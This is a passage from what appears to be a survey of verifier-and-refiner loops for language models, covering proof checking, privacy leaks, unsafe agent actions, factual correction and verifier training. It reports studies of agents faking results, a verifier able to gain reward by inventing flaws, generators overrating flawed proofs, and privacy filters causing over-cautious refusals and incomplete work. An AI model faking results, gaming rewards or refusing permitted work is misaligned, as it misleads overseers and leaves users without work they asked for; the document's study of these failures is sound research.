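|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
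| Sun's step-level verifier | 8 | 10 |

All three simpler verifiers accepted Aletheia's flawed proof of Problem 7, which applied a real theorem without showing that its conditions held. The step-level verifier caught the error because it had to write those conditions down.

It wrongly rejected three proofs that relied on unstated conventions. Aletheia's correct proof of Problem 7 assumed that a certain group was linear, as specialists in the area do. Both proofs of Problem 10 divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but experts would assume they are positive in practice. In a pipeline, the refiner could answer such objections by stating the assumption, but if the assumption was not part of the problem, the revised proof would establish a weaker theorem.

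The step-level verifier classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as reading sentence by sentence. Its advantage was that it accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, although with so few, its true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when Sun asked it simply to find flaws or gaps, but Sun suspects it had learned from online discussion of FirstProof.

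### Checking proofs in Lean

A proof checker such as Lean avoids these judgments, since a persuasive but invalid argument can't pass it. It also lets people trust proofs that are too long to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that L. Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

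The disadvantage of formal verification is the work of translating the proof. Rethlas answered Anderson's question in 45 minutes, but a second agent, Archon, then took about 80 hours to turn the proof into roughly 19,000 lines of Lean. Archon had to fill small gaps that Rethlas's verifier had accepted, though Ju and colleagues say a human mathematician would consider them negligible.

In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) announced solutions to five IMO problems and almost a third of a list of 66 number theory conjectures, using a GPT-5 pipeline that ends in a Lean check. But formalisation took longer than they expected, and they warned readers not to treat any of the proofs as correct yet.

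Because Lean can't catch a misstated theorem, Le Duc and Liberti's design has a person compare the formal assumptions and conclusion with the original. *Turing Agent* describes a system that gives this task to a language model. One type of agent translates the theorem into Lean and checks whether the meaning is preserved. Another builds the proof, breaking it into smaller claims when necessary. Lean must check that these claims together imply the larger one before the agents start proving them. The system also reviews the meaning of intermediate claims that seem doubtful, and compares the finished proof with the original argument.

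Turing Agent translated the statements of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, and Lean accepted 97% to 99% of the translations, depending on the underlying model. Only 57% to 62% also kept the original meaning. Claude Code, the best alternative tested, scored 17 to 32 points lower on that stricter measure. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the meaning was kept, so the stricter measure depends on the kind of review that Lean is supposed to replace.

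Turing Agent also completed Lean proofs for three problems from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The hardest required 108 verified auxiliary claims. It concerned the variation in how many clauses can be added to a random logical formula before it becomes unsatisfiable.

For another of the three, the manuscript's full result concerns number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Turing Agent proved a theorem that covers only characteristic zero, which includes the ordinary rational numbers. Lean's acceptance is conclusive only for the exact statement proved, so it does not establish the positive-characteristic result.

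## How well do they catch privacy leaks, unsafe actions and false statements?

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, but an accurate email can still tell its recipient something they shouldn't know, and an agent can do harm while following an instruction correctly. The generator could often have recognised the fault if asked. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o classed private details in the PrivacyLens test cases as sensitive 98% of the time. When it acted as an agent in those cases, it leaked such details 33% of the time, even though it was prompted to respect privacy. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. In one example it wrote, "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now".

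Users may not notice these leaks, because the agent often still completes the task. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built on OpenClaw, a personal agent program, on 240 steps of work such as planning a family reunion. The assistant had 87 privacy failures, 67 of them on steps where it completed the user's task.

### What makes a disclosure improper

PrivacyLens describes a privacy norm with five elements (sender, recipient, subject, type of information and conditions of sharing). These come from contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone first shared that information, so no fact is private in itself.

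One case in ConfAIde, another privacy benchmark, tests whether a model accounts for a change of recipient. Three people discuss a secret about a colleague along with ordinary business, and then the colleague joins the meeting. The model has to write a summary that includes the business and leaves out the secret.

The benchmark *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) gives each fact two labels, one for whether the task requires it and one for which people may know it. For example, a scheduling assistant needs to be given the fact that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Human annotators agreed with the first label 86.5% of the time and the second 80.6%, so some verdicts are open to dispute.

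Their results also show which facts are hardest to protect. GPT-5.6-Sol, working as a single agent, shared only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. It shared 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant to the decision but should not have influenced it. Emily's progress in John's email is an example of the last kind, because it looks like evidence that the therapy works.

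### Sorting the facts before writing

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *1-2-3 Check* that a single model is overloaded when it has to interpret the setting, spot private content and write a summary all at once. In their pipeline, an extractor lists the events in a meeting transcript, a checker labels each event private or public, and an executor writes the summary.

The experiments on ConfAIde covered eight arrangements of two or three agents. In some, the executor received only the public events, and in others it received every event with a label. Some executors could also read the transcript. The table shows the best arrangement for each model and two single-agent baselines. The "guided" baseline gives one agent the same instructions as the three agents, which are to list the events, label them and then write.

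| Model and method | Leaks the secret | Omits public information | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, single agent | 29.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, guided single agent | 3.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three agents | 3.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o, single agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o, guided single agent | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, three agents | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |

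The guided agent leaked no more than the three agents, and with GPT-4o it leaked less. The three agents' advantage was keeping more of the public information. That advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because these are the best of eight arrangements on the same test. The standard errors for GPT-4o's combined scores are also five to seven points.

Li and colleagues also report an 18-point fall in leaks for GPT-4o. That figure matches the result for a different arrangement, which cut leaks from 23% to 5% but raised omissions from 12% to 20%. The share of summaries with either fault fell only from 26.3% to 24.5%.

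Sorting the facts first makes the executor dependent on the labels. When the GPT-4o executor received only the events marked public and no transcript, it still leaked the secret 15% of the time. The secret must have reached the executor through a labelling mistake, which it had no way to detect.

On PrivacyLens, the three-agent design raised the share of leak-free actions by 15 to 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while helpfulness fell from 2.56 to 2.53 on a scale of 0 to 3. With o3, over 92% of actions were leak-free, but helpfulness was below 1.6. Li and colleagues note that developers have to write the privacy rules by hand for each field, such as law or medicine, and that running several agents in sequence may be too slow for live customer support.

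### Judging each disclosure

PrivacyChecker, the method in *Privacy in Action*, fits into one prompt. The model lists every flow of information the task would involve, with its five elements. It marks each flow Yes or No with a short reason, then writes the message, leaving out or generalising whatever it marked No. Developers can put the prompt in the agent's general instructions, build it into a tool such as the one that sends email, or offer it as a separate tool.

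Across 493 PrivacyLens cases, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. Qwen3-8B, a small model run without extended reasoning, improved less, from 39.8% to 24.2%. Helpfulness fell moderately, from 2.69 to 2.45 for GPT-4o. Writing out the judgments was important, especially for weaker models. When Qwen3-14B made the judgments without writing them out, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%.

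Wang and colleagues read all 36 of DeepSeek-R1's remaining leaks. In 18, the model had wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable. In 11, it had judged correctly but disclosed the information anyway. In three, it had failed to list the information flow, and the other four came from unstable grading. A separate check of the finished message might catch the 11 that the model had judged correctly, but the 18 require better judgment.

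Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker as a filter that checks and rewrites each message between agents before it goes out. Their scenarios involve teams making decisions, such as whether a patient can leave hospital. In two of the three set-ups, each person has an agent that holds only that person's information, so the agents must ask one another for facts.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Sol with no privacy instruction and with a strict one. "Violations" is the share of inappropriate facts the system shared, and "completeness" is the share of necessary facts it gathered.

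| Set-up | Violations, no filter | Violations, filter | Completeness, no filter | Completeness, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no instruction | 20.0% | 16.1% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| Coordinator, no instruction | 45.6% | 36.7% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Peer to peer, no instruction | 31.8% | 24.0% | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| One agent, strict | 6.5% | 6.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Coordinator, strict | 17.6% | 13.2% | 55.4% | 51.4% |
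| Peer to peer, strict | 10.3% | 8.4% | 50.1% | 45.1% |

The strict instruction reduced violations more than the filter did, but agents given it also shared far fewer of the facts the task required. Adding the filter to the strict instruction lowered violations by another 0.3 to 4.4 points and completeness by 3.5 to 5 points. The standard errors on the filtered violation rates are 1.4 to 4 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

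In *PiSAs*, a single agent had a violation rate of about 6% with the filter. Without the filter, the rate was 6.5% in a smaller experiment that used the same high reasoning setting as the filter test. The paper's main comparison makes the filter look far more effective because it uses an unfiltered rate of 24.8% from a different set of runs.

A privacy verifier also has to read the information it protects, so each added agent is another place that information can leak from. Shared storage makes this worse. Under the strict instruction, when Gupta and colleagues gave the peer-to-peer agents a common memory as well as private ones, completeness rose from 50.1% to 64.3%, but the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person's agent or its memory also rose, from 14.9% to 35.6%. A pipeline that keeps its drafts and critiques where every agent can read them could have the same problem.

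### Checking the plan before acting

PrivacyFlow, a method from Staab and colleagues, reviews an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. A planner lists each piece of information the plan would send, where it came from, and what the recipient already knows. Another agent works out what the recipient could infer. In one pilot case, a meeting agenda mentioned "remediation actions" and deviations from a procedure, which implicitly revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. A filter that looked only for direct mentions of the audit would have missed this.

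A judge then approves the plan, blocks it, asks the user, or sends it back for revision. The revision should leave out a sensitive detail if possible, and otherwise make it vaguer or mask it. In John's email, masking Emily's name might not hide her identity if Sarah knows who his clients are.

Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 5,873 tasks in simulated email, calendar and notes accounts. Without it, an agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on about 617 tasks. PrivacyFlow fixed 382 of these leaks, a repair rate of about 62%, and introduced 57 new ones, a breakage rate of about 1%. The model leaked slightly more often with a simple instruction to preserve privacy than without one.

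But PrivacyFlow made the agent less useful, fixing 73 failures to do what the user wanted and introducing 240. Of the new failures, 201 were on tasks where the agent leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow. In 23 of those, the agent took no action, mostly because it refused. In the other 178, it acted but left the job incomplete, often by omitting a detail the recipient needed. Counting only refusals would therefore miss most of the harm from over-caution.

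The tasks came in sequences of four to eight. The table shows how many sequences had no leaks, and how many of those also met every request in full.

| Model | No leaks, unaided | No leaks, PrivacyFlow | No leaks and fully useful, unaided | No leaks and fully useful, PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
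| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 7.7% | 15.4% |

By the stricter standard, PrivacyFlow made GPT-5.4 worse. It also took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some models often asked the user for guidance. GPT-5.4 did so on 89.4% of tasks, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The "user" was another language model that approved most plans, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to so many questions. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and judged the results.

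### Stopping unsafe actions

Agents show a similar gap between judgment and behaviour when an action could delete files or lose money. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools. Models recognised the risk over 98% of the time from a short abstract description, and 60% to 88% from the full record of the run. When they had to choose the next action, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

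Every case in the recognition tests contained a risky action, so a model that answered "yes, this is risky" to everything would have scored 100%. The scores therefore can't separate knowledge of risk from a tendency to say yes, and they don't measure how often a verifier would stop a harmless action.

Tang and colleagues built a verifier that exploits the gap. The agent proposes an action, and an "abstractor" turns the situation into a general description. The verifier then either accepts the action or writes a critique, after which the agent tries again. All three roles use the same model. In one case about sharing financial data, adding the abstractor changed the verifier's critique from a concern about the date range to an objection that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

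| Model | Safe actions, no safeguard | Safety prompt | Verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Across all eight models, the average rose from 14% with no safeguard to 45% with a safety prompt and 69% with the verifier. The safety prompt alone, with no second pass, therefore achieved much of the improvement. The verifier had little effect on helpfulness for most models. On a scale of 0 to 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 1.52 with the safety prompt to 1.45 with the verifier, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.79 to 1.12.

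In tests with GPT-4o mini, the first round of critique produced most of the gain in both safety and helpfulness, so Tang and colleagues recommend a single round. Even with one round, each rejected action requires at least three more calls to describe the situation, judge the action and propose another.

### Turning requirements into constraints

Tang's verifier still relies on a language model to weigh the whole situation. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, give the language model smaller questions and leave the logic to a solver. They illustrate the method with a user who wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel that starts on the day of arrival if the agent books a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge handles this in three steps:

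1. A language model breaks the request into separate constraints and lists the facts needed to test them.
2. The system reads prices, dates and other structured data directly from the tools' output, and asks a language model about anything else.
3. It writes the constraints in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving properties of code, and a solver called Z3 tests them.

The cost constraint passes, since 750 ≤ 800. The date constraint requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival if there is a flight. It fails because check-in is on 15 March and arrival is on 16 March, so the solver rejects the bookings.

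The example also shows how a translation can go wrong. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, but the formal constraint also allows any later day, so a stay starting on 18 March would pass. As with Lean, the solver's result is certain only for the statement it receives. Zhou and colleagues found that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors came from breaking up the request or extracting the facts.

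The FormalJudge paper compares its method with ordinary language-model judges on records of agents at work, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model. On safety tests with a GPT-4o agent, FormalJudge's verdicts were right 77.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for direct judgment and 68.7% when the judge wrote checks in Python. The advantage was larger for detecting agents that faked results, where FormalJudge scored 90% to 97%, depending on the agent, and direct judgment scored 61% to 71%. One likely reason is that FormalJudge ignores an agent's explanations and looks only at its actions and their results.

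The reference labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so these figures measure agreement with that panel. Claude Opus 4.5 was both on the panel and tested against it, so any mistake it shared with the majority would count as a correct answer.

Agents can also use FormalJudge's feedback to revise their work. In a separate experiment, agents received the Dafny constraints, the violations and an explanation, and then tried the task again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety accuracy had risen from 70.7% to 99.8%. When it revised without structured feedback, its accuracy fell. Its accuracy reached 83.5% with feedback from a judge prompted with worked examples, and 85.5% with feedback from one prompted to reason step by step. Weaker models also improved with the formal feedback but finished much lower. Qwen-14B rose from 34.3% to 74.2%, and Qwen-7B from 30.8% to 49.4%.

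Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to feedback that identifies exactly which condition the agent broke. But an agent that can see the constraints can also satisfy a faulty constraint, for example by moving the Paris hotel to 18 March. The experiment measured only safety, not how many tasks the agents still completed, and an agent that booked nothing would not break either of the Paris constraints.

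### Correcting false statements

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presented Detect, Critique and Refine (DCR), an influential early design for factual text. DCR corrects summaries against a source document. First, MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the source. For each sentence it flags, a critique model identifies the wrong words, explains the error and suggests a fix. A refiner then edits the summary using all the critiques together.

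Wadhwa and colleagues used examples written by GPT-4 to fine-tune Llama models for the critique and refinement steps. They then removed steps to see what each contributed, retraining the Llama models for each version. The table shows the share of interview summaries that GPT-4 rated as more accurate after revision. Many summaries had no errors before revision, so even a perfect system would score well below 100%.

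| Steps used | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | 11% | 13% |
| Critique, refine | 1% | 25% |
| Detect, refine | 9% | 19% |
| Detect, critique, refine | 17% | 21% |

A separate detector can improve a weak model's critiques but worsen a strong one's. The Llama critique model had learned to answer "no error" almost every time, and without the detector it missed 99% of the errors that people had marked. When MiniCheck chose the sentences to critique, the Llama model's critiques matched the human explanation for 58% of errors. GPT-4 did better without the detector, matching 76% of errors alone and 61% with MiniCheck, which failed to flag over a third of them.

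More detailed critiques also helped. An untuned Llama 3 refiner improved 8% of summaries in a second dataset, UltraChat, when the Llama critic only pointed to the wrong words, and 18% when the critic also gave an explanation and a suggested fix.

GPT-4 judged that DCR with a fine-tuned Llama 3 made only 1% of interview summaries and 4% of UltraChat summaries worse. Wadhwa and colleagues also report that the share of summaries passing MiniCheck rose by 22 to 24 percentage points, but DCR uses MiniCheck to select the sentences it fixes, so that measure favours the method. DCR's main drawbacks are that it needs extra model calls and a reliable detector, which may not exist for qualities less clear-cut than factual accuracy.

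Later systems changed parts of this design. MAMM-Refine (2025) kept the three steps but used two different language models as the detector. In 2026, SAFE moved the check to each step of an answer, and CAR added a decision about whether to edit.

Microsoft's commercial product Researcher has a Critique option that adds a second pass of this kind, in which one model detects problems, critiques them and refines the output. Wadhwa and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest that a strong model may not need a separate detector.

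## What is gained by training only one component?

Training one component takes less compute than training all three roles, as MALT does, and makes it easier to trace the source of an improvement. The risk is that an untrained component fails to make use of the improvement. Most researchers have focused on training the verifier, and an early study of refiners helps explain why.

### Training the refiner

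In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to repair their own solutions without examples from a stronger model. They showed each model one of its wrong solutions beside one of its right ones and asked it to explain the errors. They kept a critique only if the model could use it to reach the right answer. About a quarter of LLaMA-2-13B's 56,843 critiques on GSM8K passed the filters. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to write a critique and a correction from the problem and the wrong solution alone.

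The benefit of training the refiner depended on which drafts it received. Gemma-7B started at 36.3% on GSM8K. When true labels were used to select the drafts for revision, an untrained refiner raised accuracy to 37.7% and a trained one raised it to 47.4%. Training had increased the share of wrong drafts it corrected from 2% to 17%. With GPT-4 as the verifier, the trained refiner raised accuracy to 42.5%. With a verifier fine-tuned from Gemma itself, accuracy reached only 36.7%.

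More training data for the refiner didn't solve this problem. When drafts were chosen using GPT-4 or the true labels, LLaMA-2's accuracy rose as the training set grew to about 10,000 examples, then levelled off. When they were chosen using LLaMA-2's own verifier, extra data made no clear difference.

A trained refiner can also lower accuracy when paired with a poor verifier. In a test that started from a stronger version of LLaMA-2, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 31.5% when GPT-3.5 was used to select drafts for revision, but rose to 51.4% when the true labels were used instead.

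Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one model should write both the critique and the correction. The table shows LLaMA-2's accuracy on GSM8K development problems, with true labels as the verifier.

| What the critique covers | Critique and correction in one pass | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|
| First error only | 49.5% | 43.6% |
| Every step | 46.4% | 47.0% |

One study concluded that separating critique from refinement is unnecessary and lowers accuracy. Its results support this when the critique covered only the first error, but separate modules did slightly better when it covered every step. The study used only one model, now well behind current ones, so it is weak evidence against a separate refiner in general.

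### Why right-or-wrong labels don't teach diagnosis

A label can be used to check a verifier's verdict, but not its explanation. One problem in Wu and Raghunathan's study of verifier training is to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, but a draft gave 54. An untrained Qwen3-8B verifier rejected the draft, but in its critique it calculated 54 again and concluded that the draft was right. Training that rewards only the verdict would give this report full reward, even though a refiner that followed the critique would leave the wrong answer unchanged.

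*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the two skills. The generator stayed fixed and revised its own drafts, while a separate verifier was trained in stages. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH benchmark.

| Verifier training so far | Verdicts correct | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | – | 36.9% |
| Imitating critiques that had led to correct revisions | 66.5% | 44.2% |
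| Then a reward for correct verdicts | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Then an added reward for correct revisions | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The verdict reward made verdicts 12 points more accurate but raised final accuracy by less than 2 points. Adding a reward for correct revisions raised final accuracy by another 2.7 points.

Rewarding only the revisions caused a different problem. The verifier got better at judging either right or wrong drafts, but worse at judging the other kind. When the reward depended on whether the final answer was right, the verifier became too cautious and left many errors alone. When the reward for repairing a wrong answer was five times the reward for preserving a right one, the verifier repaired more errors but also led the generator to abandon right answers.

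Two other studies support training for both skills. *RefCritic* (2025) found that rewarding successful refinement improved refinement, and that training on verdicts first also helped. *Learning the Loop, Not just the Page* (2026), which trains models to build websites, found that rewarding both skills worked better than rewarding either alone, and that introducing the two rewards in stages worked better than mixing them from the start.

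Programming provides a more direct test of a critique, because the system can run the revised program. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and used an unchanged copy of the same model as generator and refiner. The verifier first learned to imitate critiques written with access to the test results. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when the revised program passed its tests.

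The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Xie and colleagues report repairs and breakages as shares of all problems, and the table converts them to the rates used here.

| Verifier | Correct after one round | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Imitation only | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |

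Training by imitation improved the verdicts and repaired more wrong outputs, but it also broke more correct ones, which cancelled the gain. Reinforcement learning improved both the repair rate and the breakage rate. After five rounds, accuracy reached 16.2%.

The trained verifier also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator that it had not trained with. One round of the verifier's critiques raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, GPT-4o scored higher with its own critiques (34.8%) than with the verifier's (33.4%).

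### Self-Trained Verification

A reward based on revisions reflects only whether the verifier's whole report led to a good result. Wu and Raghunathan's method, Self-Trained Verification (STV), gives the verifier a more detailed target. It relies on the fact that a model that can't find an error unaided can often find it when shown a reference solution, because it can then compare two arguments and doesn't have to solve the problem.

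STV uses the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, the draft and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the draft. Training works as follows:

1. The generator attempts a training problem.
2. The student writes a verdict and critique of that attempt.
3. At each point in the student's report, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next word, given the reference solution.
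4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. A separate reward encourages the student to reach the correct verdict.

In symbols, training minimises

L(θ) = E[D(V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*))] + λL_RL(θ).

Here x is the problem, y is the generator's draft and y* is the reference solution. V_θ is the student and V* is the teacher. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. E is the average over training problems and the generator's attempts at them. L_RL is the loss from the verdict reward, weighted by λ. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

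The student practises on drafts like those it will later check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) makes a similar argument for agents that carry out computer tasks. A strong model's demonstrations of checking its own work show a weaker model few of the mistakes the weaker model will make. The paper proposes letting the weaker model attempt the task, then having the stronger one take over to check and repair the result.

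In STV, the student also practises on its own wording. When Wu and Raghunathan trained the student to imitate the teacher's finished reports, the pipeline didn't improve. They suggest that a student trained this way struggles once its report departs from what the teacher would have written, though they don't claim that imitation always fails.

### What STV achieved

The main tests used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier on two sets of about 150 mathematics problems. In 32 earlier attempts at each problem, the model had solved the "hard" ones less than 20% of the time and had never solved the "hardest" ones. Wu and Raghunathan removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, and ran the pipeline 32 times on each remaining problem, for up to 20 rounds. They also split a set of science questions by difficulty in the same way.

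| System | Maths, hardest | Maths, hard | Science, hardest | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | – | – | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | – | 20.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | 5.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 2.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | – | – | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The larger models made only one attempt, so the comparison shows that a small model can reach answers they usually miss, but not that it does so with less computation. The STV verifier was also trained for these kinds of problems with reference solutions available, while the larger models received no such training in the experiment. This may help explain the especially large gains in science.

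A fairer test of the loop compared revision with fresh sampling using the same number of drafts for each. With the original generator and the STV verifier, repeatedly revising a draft worked better than writing new drafts and picking one that the verifier accepted.

Other ways of training the verifier achieved much less on the mathematics problems. Rewarding correct verdicts helped only slightly, and adding a reward based on GPT-5.2's grades of the critiques had little effect.

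STV also made smaller verifiers useful. On the hard mathematics problems, a 4B verifier brought the 8B generator to 26.4%, almost as high as the trained 8B verifier did. A 1.7B verifier brought it to 21.7%, about the same as an untrained 8B verifier did.

The trained critiques still contain mistakes. In one problem, a watch loses two and a half minutes a day, and the draft treated 140 hours on the watch as 140 hours of real time. The STV verifier correctly rejected the draft, but its critique called the 140-hour figure wrong and then calculated the same figure. The critique reached the real issue only at the end, when it suggested using the actual elapsed time.

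### Better verdicts or better critiques?

Wu and Raghunathan tested the value of the critiques by replacing the verifier's verdicts with correct ones. Every version of the loop then stopped at the first right answer, so only the critiques could cause differences between versions. In the baseline, the refiner received the same message each time: "Your solution appears to be incorrect."

On the hard mathematics problems, critiques from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over the baseline, and STV critiques raised it by a further 3.2 points. The untrained model could therefore already write useful critiques when something else identified the wrong drafts, and training made its critiques more useful.

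In the ordinary loop, where the verifier makes its own verdicts, STV outperformed the untrained verifier by 6.8 points, about twice the gain from its critiques in the test with true verdicts. Better verdicts probably account for much of the difference, although the effects of better verdicts and better critiques may not simply add up.

The verifier's verdicts matter more as the loop gets longer. An untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, so the higher scores were not evidence of better answers. Pan and colleagues found a similar gap when one model both edited and judged essays, but here the answers had a definite standard of correctness.

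When the two verifiers had accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by STV were about three to five times as likely to be correct as those accepted by the untrained verifier. STV's acceptances also became more reliable as the loop continued and accepted more solutions, while the untrained verifier's did not.

### Training the generator with the verifier frozen

In the second stage, Wu and Raghunathan stop training the verifier and train only the generator, a method they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The generator writes a draft, receives the verifier's critique and revises, sometimes over several rounds. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the verifier's approval of a wrong answer does not raise the reward.

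One experiment started with a generator that had been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. The generator was expected to get better at using critiques, but its first drafts improved too. Without any verifier, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps produced no gain.

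Another experiment tested how much of this depended on the trained verifier. In one version, the generator critiqued its own drafts during training. In another, it practised continuing from the first half of a reference solution. The table combines results for the hard and hardest problems.

| Generator training | First draft | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
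| Continuing from half a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with its own critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the STV verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Training with self-critique produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first drafts, so most of that improvement came from practising revision and did not require a specially trained verifier. The STV verifier made more difference over 20 rounds, adding almost four points.

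The generator that had received only ordinary training was the one generator that did better with fresh drafts than with revised ones, even though the STV verifier improved both methods. According to Wu and Raghunathan, this is because it had trained only for its first attempt and had never learned to use feedback. Improving the generator alone can therefore make a model better at answering without making it a good refiner.

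One drawback of freezing the verifier is that it can't adapt as the generator improves and makes different mistakes. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) argues that a verifier should adapt to the model that uses its feedback. Its critiques have to be simple enough for that model to act on but demanding enough to improve its work, and the right balance changes during training.

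### Grading the critique itself

STV needs a reference solution for each training problem. For proofs that lack one, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses expert judgments instead. Mathematicians scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score came to the expert's.

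This left a loophole. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw, and still receive the full reward. To close it, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training data by grading the verifier's reports. The verifier's reward then became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

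where the three terms cover the report's format, the accuracy of its score and the quality of its criticisms. Because the terms multiply, a correct score earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the criticisms zero.

The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. But the meta-verifier both rewarded the verifier and measured the quality of its reports, so the verifier may have learned some of the meta-verifier's preferences as well as how to diagnose problems better. Wu and Raghunathan's weak result with GPT-5.2 as a grader does not resolve this uncertainty, since they had no access to the original meta-verifier.

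The DeepSeek team next used the verifier to train a generator. When asked to write a proof and assess it, the generator had tended to rate its proof as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The team therefore rewarded both the proof, with a weight of 0.76, and the self-assessment, with a weight of 0.24. A fundamentally flawed proof receives no reward if the generator rates it as perfect, but can receive 0.24 if the generator gives it a score of 0 and describes the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

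The researchers then repeated the process so that the verifier kept up with the generator. The new proofs contained errors that the verifier sometimes missed, and these proofs became its next training examples. To label a proof automatically, the system produced many reports on it and used the meta-verifier to check the faults they listed. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring reports, the proof received that score. If no report found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

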